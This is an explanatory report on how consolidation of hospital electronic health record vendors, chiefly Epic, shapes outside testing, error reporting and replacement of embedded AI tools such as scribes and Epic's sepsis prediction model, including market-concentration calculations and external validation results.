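# How the consolidation of software platforms affects independent safety checks on AI tools: evidence from electronic health records

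## Hospital record systems, the AI tools inside them, and who checks those tools

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital or clinic uses to keep patient records, order tests and treatments, and bill for care. A few companies, including Epic, Oracle Health and Meditech, make and license most of the EHRs in American hospitals. Hospitals now also run artificial intelligence (AI) tools inside these systems. Some estimate a patient's chance of becoming dangerously ill, and others draft doctors' notes. The EHR vendor often supplies these tools, and a fault in one can harm patients in many hospitals at once. The vendor partly determines how well anyone else can catch the fault, because its software holds the data, runs the tool and is hard to replace.

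### The record in a hospital day

When a patient arrives with a fever, a clerk registers them in the EHR. A nurse records their temperature and blood pressure there, and a physician reads their history and medication list, then orders blood tests and an antibiotic from the same screen. The laboratory sends its results to the chart, the pharmacy fills the antibiotic order from it, and after discharge the billing office calculates the charges from what everyone entered. *Electronic Health Records*, a guide from ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, lists what an EHR contains, including demographics, billing data, progress notes, diagnoses, medications, immunization dates, radiology images and laboratory results.

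Paper records are no longer a real alternative to electronic health records (EHRs) in hospitals. *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024*, ONC's final formal count, describes EHR adoption among these hospitals as ubiquitous. An AI tool therefore gets nearly all its data from the EHR, and staff will see its results on the EHR screen.

### Predictive models and AI scribes

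A predictive model is software that estimates the chance of an event, such as readmission or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), from a patient's data. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes a simple one used at two hospitals, the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System. Bedside monitors or nurses enter the patient's breathing rate, oxygen flow and saturation, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature, level of consciousness and any new agitation into the record. The software converts each set of observations into a score from 0 to 8 or more. One badly abnormal sign or several moderately abnormal ones can raise the score enough to require a response. Under the protocol, staff observe the patient more often at a low score and call the medical emergency team immediately at the top of the scale.

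Other models also use laboratory results, diagnoses and prescriptions, and in a machine-learning model an algorithm derives the weights from past patients' records. Clinicians see much the same thing with any of these models, either a number beside the patient's name or an alert that interrupts their work, often with little indication of how the software produced it.

An AI scribe is a generative tool, meaning one that produces new text, that records a visit and drafts the clinical note. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, breaks the process into stages. A microphone turns sound into digital data. Speech-recognition software converts the data into a transcript and may label who said what. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, then writes a draft from the transcript and from instructions about format, and the clinician edits and signs it.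 Each stage works only from the output of the one before, so early mistakes carry forward. If the software assigns a sentence to the wrong speaker, a doctor's question can end up in the note as something the patient reported. Kuhn cites a simulated comparison of five products in which omissions made up roughly three-quarters of all errors. Omissions can be harder to spot than a wrong sentence because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

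Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe using Epic's own scribe in their Amsterdam cardiology clinic. The doctor opens the patient's chart, asks for consent and taps a phone, which serves only as the microphone. A draft note appears in the chart 15 to 60 seconds after the session ends, sometimes with suggested orders. A first evaluation found that documentation took about 30% less time per visit. Meijer and de Jong also saw the scribe turn *pantoprazole*, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care. In another draft, they caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about a history of cancer. They were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but found this unsafe with the scribe's drafts.

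A careful clinician can catch the error in one draft but cannot tell how often the tool makes the same error elsewhere. Many hospitals now have AI tools in their EHRs. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals. About 52% had machine-learning models integrated with the EHR. For large language models, 31.5% already had one in the EHR and another 24.7% planned to add one within a year.

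### Native and third-party tools

A native tool is supplied by the EHR vendor as part of its system, while a third-party tool comes from another company and must connect to the EHR to work. Hospitals use a mix of tools. Everson and colleagues found that, among hospitals that used predictive models, 78% had models from their EHR developer, 51% had third-party models and 48% had built some of their own.

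AI tools from the record system's vendor and those from third parties differ in who supplies them, but they can look alike on the screen. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC, 2024) announced the scribe DAX Copilot to its staff as "embedded in Epic", but it is a third-party tool from Microsoft. HLTH's *Epic Releases Native AI Charting for Integrated Clinical Documentation* (2026) reported that Epic released a competing product, AI Charting, in February 2026. AI Charting's other rivals include tools from the startups Abridge and Ambience, according to Healthcare Dive, which put Epic's share of the acute care hospital market at more than 42% in 2024.

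An outside company needs data from the EHR, a place on the clinician's screen and, for many products, permission to write back into the record. HL7's *CDS Hooks Overview*, in the 1.0 release of a technical standard for decision-support tools, sets out how the first two can work:

1. A clinician opens a chart or starts a prescription. That moment is the "hook".
2. The EHR sends the outside tool a request with the patient's identifier. It may attach data the tool has asked for, such as the latest result of a blood-sugar test, or include a temporary access token with which the tool can fetch them.
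3. The tool computes its answer, ideally within about half a second, and returns a "card": a piece of information, a suggestion to accept or reject, or a link to an app.
4. The EHR may display the card.

The standard itself uses the word "may." The EHR side also decides which of the requested data to supply, and the two parties negotiate which data to include in their service agreement. Some of that discretion belongs to the hospital, which has privacy duties, and some to the vendor, whose software determines what is technically possible.

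Writing data back to an EHR is harder than reading from it. *Combining International Standards to Develop Clinical Decision Support for Parent Smoking Cessation* describes an app inside the EHR that fills in text in the visit note and adds entries to the problem list. Its developers used their EHR vendor's own messaging framework to tie the app closely to the chart. *From Pilot to Practice*, which covers tools that bring patients' own data into the record, reports that every pilot connected to an EHR but had persistent trouble writing to it. The teams often resorted to proprietary workarounds, and some connections were so fragile that clinicians could not access the data.

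Companies that connect to EHRs also face fees. Barker, Maisel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 digital health companies in 2022 for *A national survey of digital health company experiences*. Federal rules required vendors of certified EHRs to offer standard connections by that year. Among companies that used these connections, 47% named high fees as a substantial barrier, 41% named a lack of realistic clinical data for testing, and 40% named trouble getting the data elements they wanted. Only a fifth of the companies approached took part, and the answers are four years old, so the survey is better evidence of which barriers exist than of how serious they are today.

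A native tool avoids most of this, and patients can benefit. Meijer and de Jong point out that when a patient mentions a "diuretic", Epic's scribe can match the word to the furosemide 20 mg in the chart. A recorder that works from the conversation alone cannot. A third-party scribe could do so only with access to the chart, so the access that improves the note also gives the record system's vendor an advantage over its competitors.

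### Three checks from outside

Vendors test their own tools. An Epic vice president told Healthcare Dive that the company had tested and validated AI Charting extensively before release. Epic and its customers also track, for example, how many changes clinicians make to the drafts. This work may be good, but Epic sells the product and decides how much of the work to publish.

Independent scrutiny here means three checks that do not rely on the vendor's word. The first is outside testing, which includes external validation and local evaluation. In external validation, people who did not build a model test it on patients whose data were not used to build it. In local evaluation, a hospital tests a tool on its own patients' data. The second check is error reporting, in which staff who see a tool fail tell someone who can act on it, whether the hospital's safety office, the vendor, a regulator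 or other hospitals. The third is the ability to leave, by switching a tool off, replacing it or, at the extreme, changing the whole EHR.

A distinction from economics helps explain why these checks depend on one another. Albert Hirschman's *Exit and voice* (2008) describes two responses to an unsatisfactory relationship. Exit means withdrawing from it, for example by dropping an AI tool, and voice means trying to improve it through communication, for example by reporting an error.

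Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay that first appeared in 1974, argued that safety problems tend to bring out voice, meaning that buyers complain. Buyers who dislike the look of a car buy another, but a dangerous car makes some of them speak up because the public has a stake in the matter. Voice is also "rich and detailed", while silent exit doesn't tell producers why buyers left. Hirschman thought this detail was most valuable when producers do not yet know how to meet a new demand, which is arguably the case for medical AI now.

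Exit can also be expensive. Hirschman gave the example of a firm that buys a specialised input from one of a few possible suppliers. The firm has spent time and money teaching the supplier what it needs and would have to do so again with a new one, so in a dispute voice becomes relatively more attractive. A hospital and its EHR vendor fit this description well. But the vendor can ignore a customer who complains only because leaving is too expensive, since voice gets much of its force from the possibility of exit, even if nobody exits.

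Without test measurements, a hospital cannot tell an unlucky case from a bad tool, so it cannot judge whether to complain, leave or carry on. Error reports also give testers an idea of where to look.

### What an outside test measures

In a hypothetical example, a model monitors 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis, and issues an alert when a patient's score passes a chosen threshold.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
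|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 35 | 105 | 140 |
| No alert | 15 | 845 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags, which here is 35 of 50, or 70%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, here 35 of 140, or 25%. A lower threshold would catch more of the 15 missed patients but would usually produce more false alerts, and staff who see mostly false alerts may stop responding to them. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2, the warning score used across the NHS in England, generates a high number of false positives.

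AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank patients, regardless of the threshold. Pairing every patient who develops sepsis with every patient who does not gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs here. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient who develops sepsis has the higher score, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. An AUC of 0.8 would mean the model ranks 38,000 of the pairs correctly.

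A tool can have a respectable AUC and still perform poorly. If the same model is used at a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and it scores patients with and without sepsis exactly as before, it will catch 7 of the 10 and raise about 109 false alerts. Its positive predictive value falls from 25% to about 6%, but its AUC stays the same. A vendor's figures from other hospitals therefore cannot replace a local evaluation, even if they are all correct.

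Such tests require access to the system as well as calculations. In *Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools*, researchers had to recreate their test patients in a separate, nonproduction Epic environment before they could check whether the tools fired when they should. They entered medical histories and laboratory results into the corresponding parts of the record.

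### The public bodies, and the question

Four US federal bodies have some authority over these tools or the companies behind them. ONC runs the certification program for EHR software. Hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs, and ONC's *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* says certification assures buyers of a system's capability, functionality and security. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some but not all clinical software. The health department's inspector general can fine EHR vendors for information blocking, which is, roughly, unlawful interference with access to electronic health information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law.

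A tool's absorption into a dominant platform could weaken or strengthen each of the three checks. The effect on testing depends largely on who controls the data and what certification rules require the vendor to disclose. But when hundreds of hospitals run the same model, as they did with Epic's sepsis model, a single outside study can inform them all.

Contracts may restrict what users can say publicly about errors, and staff may be unable to tell whether a fault lies in the AI or in the record around it. But a vendor that receives error reports from all its customers can notice a pattern that no single hospital could see, and can correct the fault everywhere with one update.

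Leaving is the most complicated of the three. A hospital may be able to switch off a native tool in an afternoon but need years to replace the EHR. If the native tool has driven its competitors out of business, the hospital can stop using it but has no replacement.

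## How concentrated the market is, and how AI tools become part of the platform

Whether a hospital can replace an AI tool depends on how many companies still sell alternatives. If the tool has to run inside the hospital's record system, it also depends on the company that sells that system.

KLAS Research, which interviews healthcare organizations about the software they buy, estimates EHR market shares every year. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* reports its 2025 estimates for US acute care hospitals: Epic had 43.7%, Oracle Health 21.9%, Meditech 14.7%, TruBridge 7.6%, Altera Digital Health 2.9% and all other companies together 9.2%. Epic's hospitals are larger than average, so it had 56.9% of the beds. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth* reports 2024 bed shares of 54.9% for Epic, 22.1% for Oracle Health and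 12.7% for Meditech. Bed share is probably a better guide than hospital share to how many inpatients a fault in one vendor's software could affect.

These figures are estimates. KLAS counts signed contracts, so Epic's total may include hospitals that still run their old system. Oracle Health declined for the second year in a row to give KLAS a list of its new contracts, so KLAS worked them out from its own research and public information. But the gap between Epic and everyone else is too wide for such errors to matter much.

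### Calculating the concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) turns market shares into a single number by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding up the results. Squaring gives large sellers much more weight than small ones. A market with one seller has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and a market with five equal sellers has an HHI of 5 × 20² = 2,000.

| Vendor | Share of hospitals, 2025 | Squared | Share of beds, 2024 | Squared |
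|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 43.7% | 1,909.7 | 54.9% | 3,014.0 |
| Oracle Health | 21.9% | 479.6 | 22.1% | 488.4 |
| Meditech | 14.7% | 216.1 | 12.7% | 161.3 |
| Total | 80.3% | 2,605.4 | 89.7% | 3,663.7 |

The smaller vendors add little to the hospital figure. Including TruBridge and Altera raises it to about 2,672, and the remaining 9.2% of the market would add at most another 85 points, even if one company held all of it. Measured by hospitals, the market is slightly more concentrated than one with four equal sellers (which would score 2,500), and measured by beds, it is more concentrated than one with three (about 3,333).

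The current US merger guidelines, issued in 2023, classify a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated (Department of Justice, *Guideline 1*). Both figures are far above that, and Epic's share of hospitals alone would put the HHI over the threshold even if every other vendor were tiny. Both figures also exceed the more lenient threshold of 2,500 in the previous guidelines, from 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

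Under the guidelines, the government presumes that a merger harms competition if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. That presumption does not apply to Epic's recent growth, which has come from hospitals signing contracts with it, and a high HHI is not evidence that Epic broke the law. From 2024 to 2025, the three leading vendors' combined contribution to the hospital HHI rose by about 73 points without any of them buying another.

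### What a national index leaves out

Hospitals deal with their neighbours more than with the national market. *The relationship between hospital and EHR vendor market dynamics*, published in 2018, calculated the HHI for local markets using shares of beds. In the most concentrated third of markets, it ranged from about 5,920 to the maximum of 10,000. Even the third that the study labelled "highly competitive" included markets as high as 3,560. A hospital in one of the most concentrated markets may have no neighbour on a different system to compare experiences with.

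The HHI can also overstate competition because it counts unhappy customers the same as satisfied ones. Oracle Health has 21.9% of the market, but 30% of the Oracle customers whom KLAS sampled did not see the product in their long-term plans, and another 35% said that they might leave or that they wanted to but couldn't. Hospitals' recent choices favor Epic more strongly than the market shares do. Only two health systems with more than ten hospitals made an enterprise-wide EHR decision in 2025, and both chose Epic. KLAS analysts had already found that Epic was the only vendor large systems had picked in such decisions over the previous decade, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic gains more ground in hospital EHR market share*.

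These figures cover sales of record systems, so their biggest omission is the AI tools themselves. A market for AI tools can have many sellers who all reach clinicians through the same few EHRs. KLAS validated more than 650 healthcare AI vendors in 2025, but HIT Consultant (2025) reported that hospitals used and considered Microsoft and Epic most often.

### How the market got here

Altera's *Who actually comes last in an anticompetitive EHR Market?* (2026) says the market went from "competitive" in 2012 to "highly concentrated" by 2021, by the standards of the US competition authorities. Altera sells a competing EHR and has an interest in that conclusion. Holmgren and Apathy's academic study of hospital EHR concentration covers the same period, and KLAS's figures show the trend continuing afterward. Epic had 39.1% of hospitals in 2023, 42.3% in 2024 and 43.7% in 2025. Cerner, which Oracle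 bought in 2022 and renamed Oracle Health, had 25% in 2020, and its share has declined since.

Hospitals had sensible reasons for many of these choices, and *A problem of Epic proportion* lists several, although it is critical of the result. Hospital software is complicated and has high fixed costs, which favours big suppliers. A 2009 law, the HITECH Act, set urgent deadlines for adopting EHRs, which favoured vendors that could install them immediately. Hospitals that merged wanted one system across all their sites. The more of a hospital's neighbours use Epic, the easier it is to exchange records with them by adopting it too, which improves care but also strengthens Epic. The paper objects that all this happened without safeguards against monopoly.

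### From partner to competitor

An EHR vendor can add an AI tool to its platform by building one, buying a company that has one, or working with a partner. Epic started with partners, and until August 2025 its customers got AI scribes through integrations with companies such as Microsoft and Abridge (Tate and Blauer, 2025, *Epic's Ambient Speech Announcement 2025*, KLAS).

Working with many scribe startups also let Epic see which uses succeeded and how clinicians used the software, according to Adam Farren, chief executive of Canvas Medical, a smaller record-software company (*How Epic's AI moves could shake up the healthcare AI market*, Fierce Healthcare, 2025). Farren competes with Epic, but his point is hard to dispute because the startups' products ran inside Epic's system. He also guessed that Epic worried less about the startups than about Microsoft, which was introducing its own assistant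 to doctors.

Epic announced its own scribe in August 2025, with Microsoft as a supplier. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM*, doctors record the visit with Epic's mobile apps, Microsoft's Dragon technology produces the transcript, and Epic turns that into the final note. Microsoft continued to sell a competing product, Dragon Copilot, which it had launched that March. Epic said hospitals could keep using other companies' scribes.

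Some customers felt misled. One hospital's chief operating officer complained to KLAS that Epic had told the hospital to use a partner and then built its own version of the partner's product. This reaction was uncommon among the 35 Epic customers KLAS interviewed who had attended the announcement. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s ambient speech push could reshape market* (2025) reported that 57% reacted positively, 37% were neutral and 6% (two organizations) were negative. Customers who attend a vendor's conference probably like the vendor more than most customers do.

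Epic released the product, AI Charting, on February 4, 2026. At least seven organizations were already using it, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). An Epic vice president, Corey Miller, said that early users spent about 26% less time on documentation after hours. Epic still worked with Microsoft, but it was now using "a variety of different models" through Microsoft's cloud service, a spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's AI scribe goes live*). If one of those models changes, the scribe's drafts may change too, and an earlier test may no longer reflect how well it performs.

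### Defaults and bundles

A hospital that wants an outside scribe has to choose a company, sign another contract and set up another connection. It already has a contract with its EHR vendor, so the vendor's tool tends to become the default, which the hospital uses unless it has a reason to pick another.

Of the 35 customers KLAS interviewed, 54% said they were likely or very likely to adopt Epic's scribe within two years, mainly out of loyalty to Epic and because the scribe would be part of the record. The five organizations that had no scribe yet all expected to adopt Epic's quickly. They said so before there was a version they could test. Most of the 35 thought Epic would eventually be their only scribe vendor, as had happened with other products when Epic brought out its own version. These were intentions rather than purchases. Customers of Abridge and several other scribe companies were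 more cautious and wanted to see first whether Epic's tool would mature.

Hospitals still choose whether to activate AI features that are the default on their platform. Epic now offers about 120 ready-made AI features. Diaz (2026), in *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*, reported that Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, had declined to activate many of them and planned a gradual rollout with clinical oversight. One chief medical information officer told KLAS that Epic promotes its tools as ready to turn on, but that each one takes staff time to fit into clinical work. Anderson, Beyer and Blauer (2026), in *AI Insights from the Arch Collaborative 2026*, reported on surveys of clinicians at 12 organizations that use Epic. Fewer than a quarter of those who had taken up AI tools, from Epic or elsewhere, agreed that they had received adequate training in using AI-generated content.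 Hospitals that activate these features may therefore be moving faster than their staff can learn to check the results.

Pricing also favours the vendor's own tools. If a vendor sells a scribe as part of a package, a competitor has to persuade the hospital to pay for something it already has. The hospital may also save little or nothing by dropping the vendor's scribe, so it has one less reason to get rid of a poor product. Before the 2025 announcement, there was a rumour in the industry that Epic would charge about $80 per clinician a month, far less than most competitors. Epic's customers expected lower costs, but introductory prices may not last. KLAS Research's *Epic AI* found that most of the organizations interviewed considered Epic's AI pricing appropriate, though many were still in a cheaper early period. A director at one of them said in February 2026 that "the first year is much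 cheaper than year two." Hospital staff may depend on the tool by the time the price rises.

### Deeper access to the record

Trouble writing back to the chart also limits scribes. In *UGM FOMO generator pac02 ambient scribes to IP and ED*, a set of notes on a talk about scribes at Cleveland Clinic and John Muir Health, the physician CT Lin (2026) recorded that clinical notes linked to a patient's diagnoses were limited because the scribe could not write to the problem list, the record's running list of the patient's conditions. Lin does not name the scribe, so the problem may not have been specific to outside products. Epic released AI Charting without notes that connect each assessment to a specific diagnosis, which its developers planned to add the following month, Miller told Healthcare Dive.

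The vendor's advantage is even larger for predictions. Epic runs Cosmos, a database that pools clinical records from its customers and covers more than 320 million patients. It has used Cosmos to train Curiosity, a generative model that forecasts events such as stroke or hospital readmission. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reported that Epic plans to release Curiosity inside the EHR in March 2027, for organizations that contribute data to Cosmos. A startup would find it very hard to assemble comparable data. This could improve or weaken safety. A model trained on data from so many hospitals may work better at a new one than a model from a single institution would, and 20 healthcare organizations are helping to validate Curiosity before its release. But if Curiosity displaces other models, hospitals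 will have fewer independent predictions to check it against.

### What happened to the other scribes

Third-party scribes were widely used when Epic released AI Charting. That week, KLAS ranked Abridge first among scribes. A KLAS report from the same month found that outpatient practices increasingly preferred all-in-one software, but 57% still relied on third-party tools for ambient speech, according to Pennic (2026), in *KLAS*. The practices' answers can hardly reflect a product that had just come out, so they describe the market Epic was entering.

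Abridge responded by expanding beyond note-writing. In June 2026 it launched what it calls a clinician intelligence platform, which extends to insurance claims and nursing work, along with a rollout across Northwestern Medicine (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*). On August 17 it offered its decision-support agent to every clinician at its customers' hospitals, regardless of how they write their notes. In effect, a hospital could adopt Epic's scribe and keep Abridge for decision support. By Abridge's own count, more than 300 health systems had adopted it since April (*Context-Aware Clinical Intelligence Extended to All Partners*, 2026).

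Abridge has also found customers that don't use Epic. In September 2026 it won a place on a Department of Veterans Affairs contract, worth up to about $776 million in total, to supply scribes across the department's two record systems, neither of which is Epic's. Pennic (2026) reported in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* that the contract covers more than nine million veterans. Suki, another scribe company, connects to Epic, Oracle Health, Meditech and others. Its chief executive told Fierce Healthcare in 2025 that no single EHR's customers accounted for much of Suki's revenue.

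Microsoft led the scribe market in 2025, ahead of Abridge and Oracle Health. Yet in the KLAS interviews, its customers were the most confident that they would move entirely to Epic's scribe, partly because they were frustrated with Microsoft's prices and partly because Microsoft had helped build the replacement. Microsoft may lose sales of its own scribe while earning money as Epic's supplier. A hospital that switches to Epic's scribe may therefore get a product that is less independent of Microsoft's than its name suggests. If both use the same speech technology, both could transcribe the same drug name incorrectly.

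It is hard to tell how widely Epic's scribe is used. In 2026 Epic said that more than 85% of its customers used its AI, but that figure includes hospitals that use only the billing features. According to the August figures, the scribe was in use in more than 70 specialties, and 11 health systems used it for nurses' bedside charting. Neither of the August figures measures how many doctors have switched to it from another product.

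### The scribe becomes part of the visit

At the same August meeting, Epic introduced Ergo Visit, a tool for outpatient appointments. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to use it and that five physicians elsewhere were trying it. Before the appointment, Epic's assistant for patients, Emmie, talks with the patient through the online portal. Emmie and Art, the assistant for clinicians, then draw up a list of topics for the doctor, and Art summarizes the record. TechTarget reported that Art drafts the note during the visit and that the doctor can ask it questions as it drafts. Its answers can include information from other hospitals' records or from Cosmos.

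Seth Howard, a vice president at Epic, described the company's assistants and data network as "a single integrated system". This integration makes each part harder to judge on its own. Suppose the summary wrongly lists a patient as diabetic. The error could put diabetes on the list of topics, steer the conversation towards blood sugar and end up in the note, where it would look like the doctor's own finding. A tester who examined only the note-taking could miss the error, because the note would accurately record the conversation. Replacing one part could also be awkward, since the others may rely on its output.

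Oracle Health has gone further in rebuilding the record around AI. It developed a clinical AI agent in 2023 and 2024, and in August 2025 it launched a new EHR with AI and voice features throughout. Many of its customers are waiting to see how the new EHR turns out before deciding whether to stay, and they will be judging the AI and the record system together.

Some of the pressure on Meditech to absorb outside tools comes from its customers, who told KLAS they wanted broader features so they could drop third-party products, for example in managing hospital capacity. Meditech is also keeping more of its customers. In 2025, 84% of the hospitals on its older systems that made an upgrade decision moved to its newer one, Expanse, instead of leaving, according to TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment*.

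### Whether one integrated tool is better

When Epic released AI Charting, it argued that built-in features are better because they draw on the whole record. A survey provides some evidence for this, with 68% of users saying that summaries including notes from other organizations had shown them information they would not otherwise have found. Epic ran the survey itself, and users' impressions do not show how often a summary was wrong. Still, missing a note from another hospital is dangerous, and a summary can clearly help. A built-in tool also has fewer connections that can break.

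Research that predates the current AI tools weakly supports the same conclusion. *Single-Vendor Electronic Health Record Use Is Associated With Greater Opportunities* (Hamadi, Niazi and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,902 hospitals and found that those that bought their record software from one vendor used it more to evaluate care than those that combined products from several. This is encouraging for anyone who wants hospitals to test their own tools, but it is a correlation in survey data, and better-organized hospitals may be more likely both to standardize on one vendor and to evaluate their care.

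Competitors reply that seeing the record is only part of the job. Matthew Ko, chief executive of DeepScribe, said in MedCity News' *Do Ambient Scribe Startups Have a Future* that fields such as oncology and cardiology need more specialized tools than a general scribe, and that many Epic customers run DeepScribe alongside Epic's tools. Tom Kelly of Heidi said that clinicians need help with more than notes. Both were defending their businesses, but some hospital leaders in the KLAS interviews also planned to keep specialty products alongside Epic's scribe. Anderson and colleagues found native and third-party tools in use together and concluded that no single platform can do everything.

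A hospital that keeps a second scribe can compare the two products' drafts of similar visits and has a replacement ready if one goes wrong. It also has to pay for both, train staff on both and keep the outside scribe connected to its EHR, so a hospital with a tight budget may decide that the scribe already in its EHR is good enough.

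## What outside tests of Epic's sepsis model found

Epic's sepsis model is the best-documented case of a native tool that spread before outsiders published a large test of it. Epic released the first version in 2018. By June 2021, 170 of its customers were using it in hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That month, a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation, which found that the model performed much worse than Epic had reported.

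Hospitals had good reasons to want such a model. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, and sepsis is hard to recognize. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis."

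### How the model produced an alert

The first version was a penalized logistic regression. It multiplied each fact about a patient by a fixed weight, added up the results and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic chose the weights by fitting the model to past records from three health systems, with a penalty on large weights to keep the model from relying too much on quirks in those records. The records covered 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The inputs included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications, including antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection.

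The EHR recalculated every patient's score about every 15 minutes and triggered an alert if the score was at or above the hospital's threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) noted in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

### The first large test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues (2021), covered 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers compared the model's scores with each patient's outcome. They counted a case as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or had a diagnosis code for sepsis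 along with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that random scores would give. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, both in internal documents and with researchers at other health systems.

At the threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Subtraction gives the other counts:

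| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The positive predictive value was therefore 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded to only one alert per patient. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that staff would have had to do 109 evaluations for each case if they reassessed patients at every high score, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours.

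An alert is most valuable when clinicians haven't yet acted, so the researchers also checked which patients had received timely antibiotics. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not. The 2021 Michigan study gives this as 7%, which is a share of all 2,552 sepsis cases, not just those that clinicians were slow to treat. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reported that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. Clinicians were therefore slow to treat roughly 870 patients, and the model flagged about a fifth of them. However, it flagged 38 hospitalizations for each of those 183 patients.

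### Epic's reply

Epic said that 6 was a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would want a higher one. It also said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration, without the tuning that should come before real-world use. By Epic's count, the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

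The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC does not depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but probably missed more sepsis cases. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range.

Tuning could not have helped much either. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the first version had fixed weights. A hospital could decide who received alerts and what score triggered them, but it could not refit the model to its own patients.

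Epic was partly right that the configuration was hypothetical. The researchers left out hospitalizations that were eligible for live alerts, so they did not measure how staff would have responded. But leaving them out also avoided a source of bias, because a live alert can prompt the tests and treatment that researchers later use to identify sepsis. And Michigan did use a threshold of 6 for its live alerts, which it paused in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

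A better explanation for the gap is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Singh also gave this explanation and said Epic was not wrong in its analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. A model built on Epic's definition learns to predict the cases that clinicians recognize, at about the time they recognize them.

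A study at another hospital supports the point about definitions. Cull and colleagues (2023) identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the first version, at the top of Epic's range. They also found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts went live. This is the best evidence that the model helped patients, but Dutta and colleagues caution that it may be biased, because staff who look harder for sepsis may diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve.

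### Alerts after doctors had acted

If the model's score rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the doctor learns nothing new from the alert. Kamran and colleagues looked for this problem in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They analyzed the model's scores three times, each time with an earlier cutoff. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which may mean that a clinician already suspects sepsis.

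| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The high AUC of 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The 0.62 closely matches the 2021 result. Before clinicians had placed any of these orders, the model was no better than "a coin toss," according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). This last cutoff matters because clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the criteria in 85% of sepsis cases.

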